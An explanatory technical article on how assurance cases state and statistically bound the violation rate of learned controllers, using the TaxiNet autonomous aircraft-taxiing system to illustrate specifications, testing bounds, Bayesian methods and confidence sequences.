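# Assurance cases that state how often a learned controller violates its safety specification, and why they are tied to particular domains

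## What does it mean to state how often a learned controller breaks its safety specification?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. A developer writes one to persuade someone, typically a regulator, that a system is fit for service.

A learned controller is a control system with at least one part trained from data, such as a neural network that estimates position from camera images. Conventional control software follows written rules that people can check one by one, but a trained network contains millions of numbers set by an optimisation procedure, and nobody can list in advance what it will output for every image it might receive. Testing usually finds some images that it handles badly. An assurance case for such a system can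 therefore rarely justify the claim that it will never violate a given safety requirement. Instead, the case claims that the system will commit at most a certain number of violations in a given number of hours, miles or runs, under stated conditions.

A stated violation frequency is easy to misread because it depends on what was counted, with which instrument, per what unit and in which conditions. Two careful engineers working from the same records can produce figures that differ by a factor of thirty.

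### Claims, arguments and evidence

The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and in a given context. Authors should assert their claims "only to the specified levels of validity and confidence", and readers decide whether the evidence is enough.

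The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British safety engineers' club, sets out a common way of drawing such arguments. The main claim goes in a box at the top. Lines run down from it to smaller claims that support it, and from those to evidence such as test reports. Any claim can also have a context, which limits its scope, and assumptions, which are statements deliberately left unsupported. Drawing an argument this way makes it easier to see where to challenge it but, as SCSC points out, does not make it true.

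An assurance case for an aircraft that taxis by itself might make the top claim that, on one named runway in daylight, the aircraft runs off the side of the pavement at most once in a million taxi runs (the figures here are invented). The argument is that the aircraft can only run off if it first drifts away from the centreline and the emergency brake then fails to stop it in time. This gives two smaller claims, that the aircraft drifts in at most one run in a thousand and that the brake fails in at most one drift in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Taxi records are the evidence for the drift claim, and brake tests are the evidence for the brake claim. The named runway and daylight are the context. The case also assumes that the drifts the engineers staged for the brake tests resemble those that happen in service. If most real drifts happen on wet tarmac and the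 engineers tested the brake on dry tarmac, the top claim can be false even when both pieces of evidence are accurate.

Denney and Pai (2024) arrange their arguments in much the same way in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They start from the harmful outcome and work back through its causes, arguing at each stage that the safeguards work and that the causes are as rare as the case assumes.

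### The taxiing aircraft

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a real unmanned aircraft that follows a runway centreline without a pilot's input. A camera on the wing points towards the nose. Each image, 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, goes into a convolutional neural network with about a hundred layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional steering controller, called a PID controller, uses no learning. It computes a correction from the two errors' present values, accumulated past values and rates of change. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats.

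Boeing built an experimental system of the same design, with a network called TaxiNet, for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that also funded the work of Asaadi and colleagues. Several other groups have since used TaxiNet as a test case and measured the violations.

### Where the chance comes from

There are three possible reasons why a computer following a painted line would have a violation rate, and each calls for different evidence.

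The controller itself may behave randomly. Some learned controllers assign a probability to each possible action and use those probabilities to pick one at random. Ordinary software can also vary from run to run because of timing. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) cites a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration, in which several threads of the program could read the same sensors without coordination. The NASA team concluded that the software could not be tested properly. The taxiing network has no such randomness. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so the same image always gives the same output, as *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) notes of its own network. Repeating a test on the same image therefore gives an engineer no new information.

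The environment may vary at random. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, write this down in the usual way:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ),  oₜ = g(xₜ, wₜ)

Here x is the true state of the vehicle, u the steering command and o the camera image. The random disturbance v affects the vehicle's motion (a gust, a patch of slippery tarmac), and the random disturbance w degrades the image (glare, a lens flare, dirt).

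A trained network also has behaviour that nobody can list in advance. This behaviour is not random, because the network's response to an image it has never received is already fixed, but people don't know what that response is. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes an example. Boeing gave the university members of the team a version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it had been trained on, and they ran it in a flight simulator under many combinations of time, weather and position. It tracked the centreline well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. On cloudless afternoons its performance fluctuated, even though the runway was bright and clear, because the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. The fluctuations disappeared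 when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. Runs that began roughly 1,350 to 1,500 metres down the runway typically ended with the aircraft off the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings. When the team repeated the failing runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, which showed that the network had caused all the failures.

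For that aircraft at that crossing, the place, the light and the starting angle more or less settle whether a violation occurs, so the probability of a violation comes almost entirely from how often the aircraft is in such a situation. Fremont and colleagues drew the time of day evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, gave rain a one-in-three chance, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Drawing only late mornings would give a much lower violation rate for the same aircraft and the same network.

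A stated rate therefore needs a stated operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work (known in regulations as the operational design domain). In one example, Denney and Pai specify taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind. Because the rate is an average over the permitted conditions, the case must also specify how often each one occurs. Rueß and Burton argue that no list of conditions will be complete for systems that work in open surroundings, because some relevant conditions are ones nobody has thought of.

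### From a hazard to something countable

"The aircraft should taxi safely" is not a requirement that anyone can count violations of. To get there, engineers need to settle what the hazard is, which property rules it out, which signal they will measure, where the threshold lies, over what span of time the property has to hold, and what unit of operation they will divide by. Worked through for the taxiing aircraft, with the two requirements that Asaadi and colleagues distinguish, the result is this:

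| Step | Tracking requirement | Pavement requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Drifting away from the centreline | Running off the side of the runway |
| Property | The aircraft stays near the centreline | The aircraft stays on the pavement |
| Signal | True cross-track error, in metres | True cross-track error, in metres |
| Threshold | 2 m to either side | Half the width of the runway |
| Time span | Start of taxi until stop or take-off | Start of taxi until stop or take-off |
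| Exposure | Taxi runs | Taxi runs |

Each row depends on a decision that the table doesn't show. The industrial partners got the 2-metre figure by asking professional pilots, while Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues the 1.5-metre figure for TaxiNet. Definitions of cross-track error also differ. Asaadi and colleagues measure it from the nose wheel, and Denney and Pai from the long axis of the aircraft's body, so the two measurements can disagree when the aircraft is at an angle to the runway. The main wheels complicate the pavement threshold. On most aircraft they stand further apart than the nose wheel is wide, so one of them is already on the grass by the time the nose wheel reaches the edge of the runway.

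A safety specification, in the sense that matters for counting, is a requirement precise enough that anyone with a record of the run can decide whether the aircraft broke it. Temporal logic is the usual language. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes one widely used version, signal temporal logic, as a formal language for requirements over real-valued signals in real time: inequalities on the signals, joined to operators that say when the inequalities must hold. Fremont and colleagues used a close relative, metric temporal logic, and wrote Boeing's requirement as

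□ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

where CTE is the cross-track error and the square means "at every moment of the run". That didn't suit their tests, many of which began with the aircraft several metres off the line and so broke the requirement before it had moved. They weakened it to

◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The diamond means "at some moment in the given interval". The whole formula requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in at most ten seconds and then stay that close until the run ends.

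Both formulas are true or false of a run, but the same logic also yields a number for how narrowly the run passed or failed, called the robustness. For the simpler formula it is the smallest value that 1.5 − |CTE| takes during the run. If the aircraft never strays more than 1.2 metres, the robustness is 0.3. If it strays 4 metres at worst, the robustness is −2.5. A count of violations throws this away and treats a wobble to 1.6 metres exactly like a trip across the grass. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust a controller while it runs, keeps the two apart by bounding the long-run frequency of violations and, separately, their average cost. (The method can't yet handle complex temporal-logic requirements, which probably excludes the ten-second formula.)

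### Two metres, or the edge of the pavement

Asaadi and colleagues treat the 2-metre limit as a reliability limit and the edge of the pavement as a safety limit. An aircraft 2.3 metres off the centreline of a wide runway is in no immediate danger, but the controller has failed to keep it within the required distance and has used up some of the safety margin. The remaining margin is roughly two seconds, because the team looked six steps of 0.33 seconds ahead and based that horizon on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

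One practical reason to count the milder event is that it happens more often, so an engineer needs less testing to estimate its rate. In more than 4,000 simulated runs of the original TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft broke the ten-second tracking requirement in 44.8% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%, so the milder violation was about five times as common. These rates are very poor for an aircraft, but TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, and the tests deliberately started it in awkward positions.

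The same study shows that the rate of runway excursions can't be calculated from the rate of tracking violations alone. Of several retrained versions of the network, one met the 2-metre tracking requirement in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. Another met it in 83% and left the runway in 0.6%. The two met the tracking requirement about equally often, but the first left the runway more than six times as often as the second. A case that counts 2-metre violations and draws a conclusion about runway excursions therefore needs a separate argument linking the two, supported by evidence about the version of the network that will fly.

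### Why the network cannot mark its own work

The word "true" in the table's "true cross-track error" causes the most difficulty, because the value readily available on board is the network's estimate. Counting how often the logged estimate exceeds 2 metres does not measure how often the true error does.

Suppose the network has a bias and reports the aircraft as 3 metres further left than it is. The steering controller steers right until the reported error is zero, then holds the aircraft 3 metres to the right of the centreline. The log shows perfect tracking, and the better the controller works, the harder the mistake is to detect from the log.

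A log of a network's position estimates does seem to miss many real deviations. Asaadi and colleagues compared a network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, taken from the simulator's internal variables. For a network trained on clear-weather images and tested under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, the estimate exceeded 2 metres in only 1% of the cases where the aircraft was more than 2 metres off. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the share was 20%. The estimate raised no false alarms in either test, so a log of it would have recorded far fewer deviations over 2 metres than occurred. Another network, trained on afternoon images, did far better in the morning, with shares between 85% and 95%, but an engineer who has only the log can't tell which situation the aircraft is in. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the estimates are biased under the bad conditions.

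According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), one version of the taxiing system scales its network's outputs so that they always fall within the safe range, yet the aircraft can still leave the taxiway. Counting violations from those outputs would always give zero. Analyses of the closed loop therefore track the real state and the estimated state separately. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) lets the controller act on the estimate and analyzes the probability that the real state eventually reaches an error, with the aircraft either off the taxiway or turned beyond the permitted angle.

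The true position is known in a simulator, but in service it has to come from a second instrument whose errors are unrelated to the camera's, or from a statistical inference that has its own margin of error. Hoxha and colleagues use statistical inference for a monitor that receives only images. The monitor outputs a lower bound on how well the vehicle is meeting its requirement, and the bound allows for errors in reading the image.

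### Per step, per run, per hour

Exposure is the amount of operation over which violations are counted. In aviation, the limit on that count is often a target level of safety, the highest accepted probability of a harmful event per unit of exposure. Denney and Pai use the example of one lateral runway excursion per million taxi operations, which they convert to an hourly rate by dividing by the average length of a taxi operation in hours. If that average is five minutes, the target becomes one excursion in about 83,000 hours of taxiing, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The target is the same, but the number is twelve times larger, so a reader who ignores the unit will think the target is laxer.

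They adjust the limit for a single operating context in a similar way. If the overall limit is one excursion per million taxi operations, and a tenth of those operations take place at dusk on a wet runway, the limit for that context becomes one excursion per 100,000 operations. This assigns the whole allowance to one context. If ten contexts each made up a tenth of the traffic and each got the same limit, the fleet could have ten excursions in a million operations while every context stayed within its limit.

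Going from time steps to runs takes a little more arithmetic. Say that the aircraft is beyond its limit in any given 0.33-second step with probability p, and that a run has n steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in the run is

P(run) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np when np is small.

A five-minute run has about 900 steps. If the per-step violation probability p is one in a million, roughly one run in 1,100 contains a violation. Twelve such runs fit into an hour, so the aircraft averages about one violating step for every 93 hours of taxiing. To keep violations to one in a million runs, p would have to be about one in a billion, roughly a thousand times lower.

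The steps aren't independent. An aircraft that is 2.3 metres off the line now will still be about that far off a third of a second later, and a shadow that causes the network to make an error on one image will still be there in the next. *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) points out that analysts often assume successive executions of a program succeed or fail independently, and that this assumption is often false and can badly distort the estimated probability of completing a mission of fixed length.

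The average number of violating steps per run is np whether or not the steps are independent, but without independence that average doesn't determine the probability that a run contains any violation. That probability can lie anywhere between p, if every violating run spends all its steps beyond the limit, and np, if no run contains more than one violating step. For the figures above, this means anywhere between one run in a million and one in 1,100. If violations typically last ten seconds, or thirty steps, the probability is about one run in 33,000. This is the factor of thirty from the beginning, and the specification has to define whether ten seconds beyond the limit counts as one violation or thirty.

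Clustering makes the aircraft look better in that example, but it can just as easily make it look worse. A single bad estimate hardly moves a heavy aircraft, but a long series of them will steer it onto the grass. Suppose that 1% of the network's estimates are badly wrong and that ten in a row are enough to cause an excursion. If the errors are independent, the chance that any particular ten images all produce bad estimates is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If the errors come from a shadow that stays in the picture for half a minute, ten in a row is normal. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico also allow for this case, in which repeated failures that are harmless alone together end the mission.

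Runs can cluster, just as steps can. Five hundred taxi runs on one cloudless afternoon share the same sunlight and shadows, so they give a much less reliable estimate of the year's violation rate than five hundred runs spread over all seasons.

The same ambiguity affects guarantees. Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds at every moment of an episode from one that holds at a single randomly chosen moment. At 99%, the first allows violations in one run out of a hundred, whereas the second allows an average of nine violating steps per 900-step run, so every run could contain some. Readers of an assurance case that claims 99% therefore need to know which kind of guarantee it means.

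### An observed rate, a bounded rate and a momentary probability

Even when the specification, instrument, domain and unit are settled, a percentage in an assurance case can mean three different things, and people regularly confuse them.

An observed rate is the number of violations divided by exposure, such as the number of runs. "The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of about 4,000 simulated runs" is an observed rate. It describes those runs without any statistical theory, but it doesn't guarantee the same rate in other runs. An aircraft with a true violation rate of one run in a hundred has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a hundred independent runs without a violation, which would make its observed rate zero.

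A bounded rate is an upper limit on the true rate, together with a confidence level and the assumptions it rests on. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, includes a TaxiNet example. A Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second starts 5 metres off the centreline and 10 degrees off course, with random noise in the camera image. The requirement concerns its position after 100 metres and has to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. The test used 381 samples, enough to keep the probability that the observed fraction differs from the true one by more than 0.1 to at most 0.001. TaxiNet did not pass. Unlike an observed rate, a pass would have applied to future runs, but only those with the same start, runway and kind of noise.

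A momentary probability refers to one aircraft at one instant. Asaadi and colleagues use an onboard program to compute the probability that the true cross-track error is currently below 2 metres, given the latest images and estimates. They call this probability an assurance measure, and in one of their scenarios it was about 95%. That does not mean that the aircraft spends 5% of its time beyond the limit, or that 5% of its runs contain a violation. A single reading cannot give the share of time that the aircraft spends within the limit over a year of taxiing. Averaging the probabilities over the whole year would give that share if they are accurate, but all the difficulties of converting steps into runs would apply to the result.

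The two kinds of number also have very different thresholds. Asaadi and colleagues treat the tracking claim as no longer true once the probability of being beyond 2 metres reaches 30%. They chose this level with their industrial partners so that the aircraft would stay on the runway without stopping too often. It is compatible with a target of one excursion in a million taxi operations, because the 30% threshold determines when the aircraft slows down or stops. The claim that it does so early enough, and often enough, to keep excursions below one in a million is separate, and only a count or a bound can support it.

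## How much failure-free operation does a bound need?

Suppose the aircraft has completed 10,000 taxi runs without leaving the runway. Its observed failure rate is zero. Its true failure rate is almost certainly above zero, but it can't be very high, or the aircraft would probably have left the runway by now.

Let p be the true probability of an excursion in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. An engineer who wants 95% confidence finds the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5% and rejects every higher value, because an aircraft with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. At confidence 1 − α, the values that remain are those with

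(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ α,  or  p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For α = 0.05, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand failure-free runs therefore support a bound of 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this aircraft has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

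Rearranged, the rule gives the amount of failure-free testing that a target p requires, n ≈ 3/p. A target of one excursion in a million taxi runs requires about 3 million clean runs, which would take about eight years to collect at an airport with a thousand runs a day. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires about 30 million clean hours, which would take one aircraft about 3,400 years of continuous operation.

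If one excursion happens along the way, the engineer has to work with the probability of seeing at most one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is n ≈ 4.7/p, so the target of one in a million now needs 4.7 million runs. Two violations raise the requirement to 6.3/p, and ten raise it to 17/p. A record with violations can still support a bound if it is long enough.

### Why testing alone falls short of very low rates

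Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to aviation's targets for its most critical systems. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing until the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

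Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up early, leaving the rarer ones for later. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

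Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record allows people to predict. For an observer who brings almost no prior belief to the question, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. To expect a billion hours with even odds, that observer would have to see a billion first. Someone with an optimistic prior belief can get there sooner, but only by assuming most of the answer. In their example the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. One prior belief that just suffices already gives the system a 46% chance of surviving the million hours before the test starts.

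Cheap computing has weakened one part of this argument since 1993. A million simulators running in parallel would get through 10¹⁰ hours in a little over a year. But a bound from simulated runs applies only to simulated runs, so someone must also show that real ones are no worse. The argument is also much weaker for modest targets. Supporting a bound of one excursion per million taxi runs takes about 250,000 hours of clean taxiing at five minutes a run, which is too much for a test programme but feasible for a large fleet over some years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

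### Adding a prior belief conservatively

The main reply to Butler and Finelli is to accept their arithmetic and add evidence from outside the test. Engineers usually have some, from simulations, design reviews, and records of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a violation-free test record, but it normally needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible violation rate. Nobody can justify every part of such a prior, and when the data contain few or no violations, the arbitrary parts can determine the result.

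Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others developed, asks the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a probability θ that the true rate is at or below some very good level ε, and a floor below which no real system could go. Many priors fit those statements. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After n clean runs, the worst prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, the bound that the assessor hopes to claim. The resulting confidence that the true rate is at most b is

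C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting C to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a driverless car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death, a figure popularized by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. If the assessor gives that only a 10% chance, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, so the method can also be stricter than the classical rule.

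For the taxiing aircraft, with a bound of one in a million and an ε of one in a hundred million, the same formula gives these requirements:

| Prior belief that the rate is at most one in 100 million | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row supports Littlewood and Strigini's complaint. An assessor who starts out 95% sure of something stronger than the claim needs no testing. The reduction in testing at 90% is justified only if somebody can defend the 90% belief, which is about a rate a hundred times lower than the one in the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such belief could come from safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify by conventional methods and perhaps contain no learned parts. It is hard to see where such belief would come from for a network like TaxiNet by itself. The method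 also never supports a bound below ε, however long the system runs without failure.

A single violation increases the required mileage far more under the conservative method than under the classical rule. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with one death on the record and a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion miles, which is again 4.7/p. The conservative method with 90% prior belief needs 3.88 billion, or about 16/p. The worst prior now places the "good" probability at the floor, where a death would be nearly impossible, so the death is strong evidence for the bad explanation.

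Even a conservative method can give a more optimistic answer when failures are recorded in less detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The distinction makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor whose log doesn't record which kind it was can regain 95% confidence with enough further clean operation. An assessor who knows the kind, and had no grounds for ruling out that the monitor was practically immune to it, falls to zero confidence and stays there. If the assessor can set a small minimum rate for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but in one of the paper's examples this takes about a thousand times as many clean decisions as with the less detailed log.

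Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use a different kind of prior belief to explain how conventional aircraft software gets approved. If assessors believe with probability f that the software contains no relevant faults at all, then the probability of n flights without a failure is

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the probability of failure per flight if there are faults. The first term doesn't shrink, however many flights follow. Test flights, perhaps a thousand of them, only have to make the second term respectable for the first few months of service with a small fleet, and those months then provide the evidence for the next few. The authors propose experiments to find out whether the numbers work and whether certifiers recognise the account. A learned controller gets little help from it, because the errors that usually turn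 up in testing leave f at about zero.

### What happens when the runs are alike or untypical

All these calculations treat each run as a fresh draw from the conditions of service. If the runs resemble one another, n overstates the evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model in which a violation in one run is followed by a violation in the next with probability λ. Violations then come in clusters with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), and for small p the clean record needed at 95% confidence grows to roughly

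n ≈ 3 / [(1 − λ)p]

If excursions come in clusters of ten, the target of one in a million requires 30 million failure-free runs instead of 3 million. In the extreme case, λ = 1, every later run has the same outcome as the first, so more testing adds no evidence. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

Salako and Zhao also let the assessor be unsure whether the runs are independent. With a 5% suspicion that successive outcomes tend to agree, conservative confidence rises with the number of clean runs, peaks, and then falls towards zero. Past a certain length, a perfect record looks more like evidence of repeated outcomes than of safety. This fall depends on the method placing all of the suspicion on the extreme case, and few engineers would believe that one taxi run determines the next million. But some test faults do have that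 effect. For example, if the instrument that should detect excursions is broken, every run looks clean.

Untypical test conditions can weaken a bound by a similar amount. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 clean runs took place in the early morning, when TaxiNet did badly, and that early mornings will make up 10% of the runs in service. The test then includes only 100 early-morning runs, so the early-morning failure rate could be as high as 3%. Even if the aircraft never left the runway at any other hour, its overall failure rate in service could be 0.3%, ten times the bound that the 10,000 runs appeared to give. The test gives no bound for conditions it did not include. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody could measure reliability in one environment and calculate it for another, because nobody knew how to describe what makes an environment stressful for software.

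### Why an update restarts the count

The clean runs are evidence about one particular controller. Retraining changes the network's parameters and therefore its output on an unknown set of images, so the old record doesn't by itself limit how often the new network will fail. Such a change can go unnoticed, as with the two retrained versions of TaxiNet that tracked the centreline about equally well but left the runway at very different rates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can also make a program worse by any amount, and that in some large systems that have been repaired many times, the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of a learned component probably can't support a reliability claim for the current one, because people can't explain the models well enough to say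 what has changed.

An assessor may still have good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate what that belief is worth in the driverless-car example, where the old version has just completed its 69 million clean miles:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the new version |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
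| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original test. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the calculation for the old version included a 90% belief in its design, while the calculation for the new one uses only the comparison with its predecessor.

Changed surroundings can have a similar effect on an unchanged system. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that has driven through a winter and moves on to an easier summer in the same city. Given a 90% belief that summer is no worse than winter, and a target of one failure in a thousand scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining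 doubt is about whether summer really is no worse.

The belief that an updated system is "no worse" than the previous version needs its own evidence. If an update changes the cabin display, say, but not the learned part, an analysis of the connections between the two can provide that evidence. A simple safety subsystem that stays the same and catches most of the learned part's errors also helps. Zhao and colleagues give this as a possible reason for treating a vehicle's overall failure rate as constant while its learned parts change.

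If a controller has no randomness, replaying the recordings can sometimes show that the old version's failure-free runs also count for the new one. If the new version gives exactly the same steering commands as the old one on every image from those runs, it would have flown the aircraft along the same paths. The runs then count for both versions, unless the developers used the recordings to train or select the new one. Once the commands differ, the aircraft would have moved differently, and its camera would have taken pictures that the recordings don't contain. Retraining changes most outputs at least slightly, so replay works better for changes to the surrounding code than for a new network.

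### Checking the tally while it grows

The classical bounds above hold if the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people check the tally every week and act on what they see. Suppose an aircraft's true excursion rate is exactly one in a million, so it should fail a test for a lower rate. It has a 5% chance of passing by completing 3 million runs without an excursion. If the engineers respond to a single excursion by extending the test to 4.7 million runs, the aircraft gets another chance to pass, which raises its total chance of passing to 7.6%.

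Restarting the count after each excursion is worse. Every attempt has a 5% chance of success, so after fourteen attempts the aircraft has probably passed at least once. The same happens when a team issues a new version after each excursion and restarts the count, if the new versions are no better than the old. An engineer who recalculates the ordinary bound after every run indefinitely is certain to find it below the true rate eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice to the 1940s and quote Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

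A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With probability 1 − α, every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary confidence interval gives this guarantee only for one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the engineer can check the results after every run and stop for any reason.

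Ramdas and colleagues explain the construction as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the excursion rate is at least one in a million. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each run, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly one in a million. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that her fortune ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. If it does reach 20 dollars, she can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence, no matter how many runs it took.

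The number of runs she needs to reach 20 dollars depends on how she bets. If she stakes everything on clean runs, she gets there after 3 million of them, as under the ordinary rule, but she loses all her money at the first excursion. She can instead put half of the dollar on clean runs and spread the other half evenly over bets suited to different rates between zero and one in a million. An excursion then costs her only part of her money. This strategy needs 3.4 million runs if all are clean and 7.8 million if there is one excursion, compared with 3.0 and 4.7 million for a test of fixed length. If she makes the same kind of bet against every possible rate, the rates she has not yet discredited form the confidence sequence.

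*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends confidence sequences, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, to events counted in continuous time, such as violations per hour. Conservative Bayesian inference needs no correction for repeated checks of the data if the assessor fixed a prior in advance. Planned checks don't affect the confidence calculated from the assessor's true prior, and the conservative confidence is never higher than that.

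Each updated version needs a new test, which a bad version could pass by luck. A team can limit this risk by dividing the 5% among the versions, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the chance of ever accepting a bad version stays below 5%. If every bet is staked entirely on clean runs, the first version needs 3.7 million of them, the second needs 4.4 million, and each later version needs about 0.7 million more than the last.

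## Can a bound be computed before the controller is used?

Engineers can calculate a violation probability before the first taxi run by combining what they know about how an aircraft moves when its nose wheel turns with a network's measured errors on stored images. Counting runs without a violation leaves out much of this knowledge. The calculated probability depends on how well the model matches the aircraft, or on how well the sampled conditions match those in service.

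### Modelling the network's errors as probabilities

Probabilistic model checking computes the chance that a random process ever reaches a forbidden state, from a finite list of states and the probability of each move between them, both supplied by the engineer. Nobody can list a probability for every camera image, so *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* replaces TaxiNet and its camera with a table that gives, for each true position, how often the network reports each possible position.

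The researchers filled in the table from 11,108 images whose true positions they knew. They divided the cross-track error into five ranges and the heading error into three. In 7,035 images the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. TaxiNet's estimate was straight for 4,748 of these, left for 2,139 and right for 148, which gives probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%. The researchers then added a simple controller, which steers left, right or straight on depending on the reported position, and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. The model checker computes the chance that an aircraft starting on the centreline either leaves the taxiway, by moving more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turns more than 35 degrees off course.

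A reader can work through the first steps by hand. On its first step, the aircraft has about a 27% chance of turning right unnecessarily, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "pointing left". Once it points right, it has about a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of a heading violation within two steps. The chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.9%. The model has only three heading ranges, so every wrong turn in it is large, and these figures illustrate the method better than they describe an aircraft.

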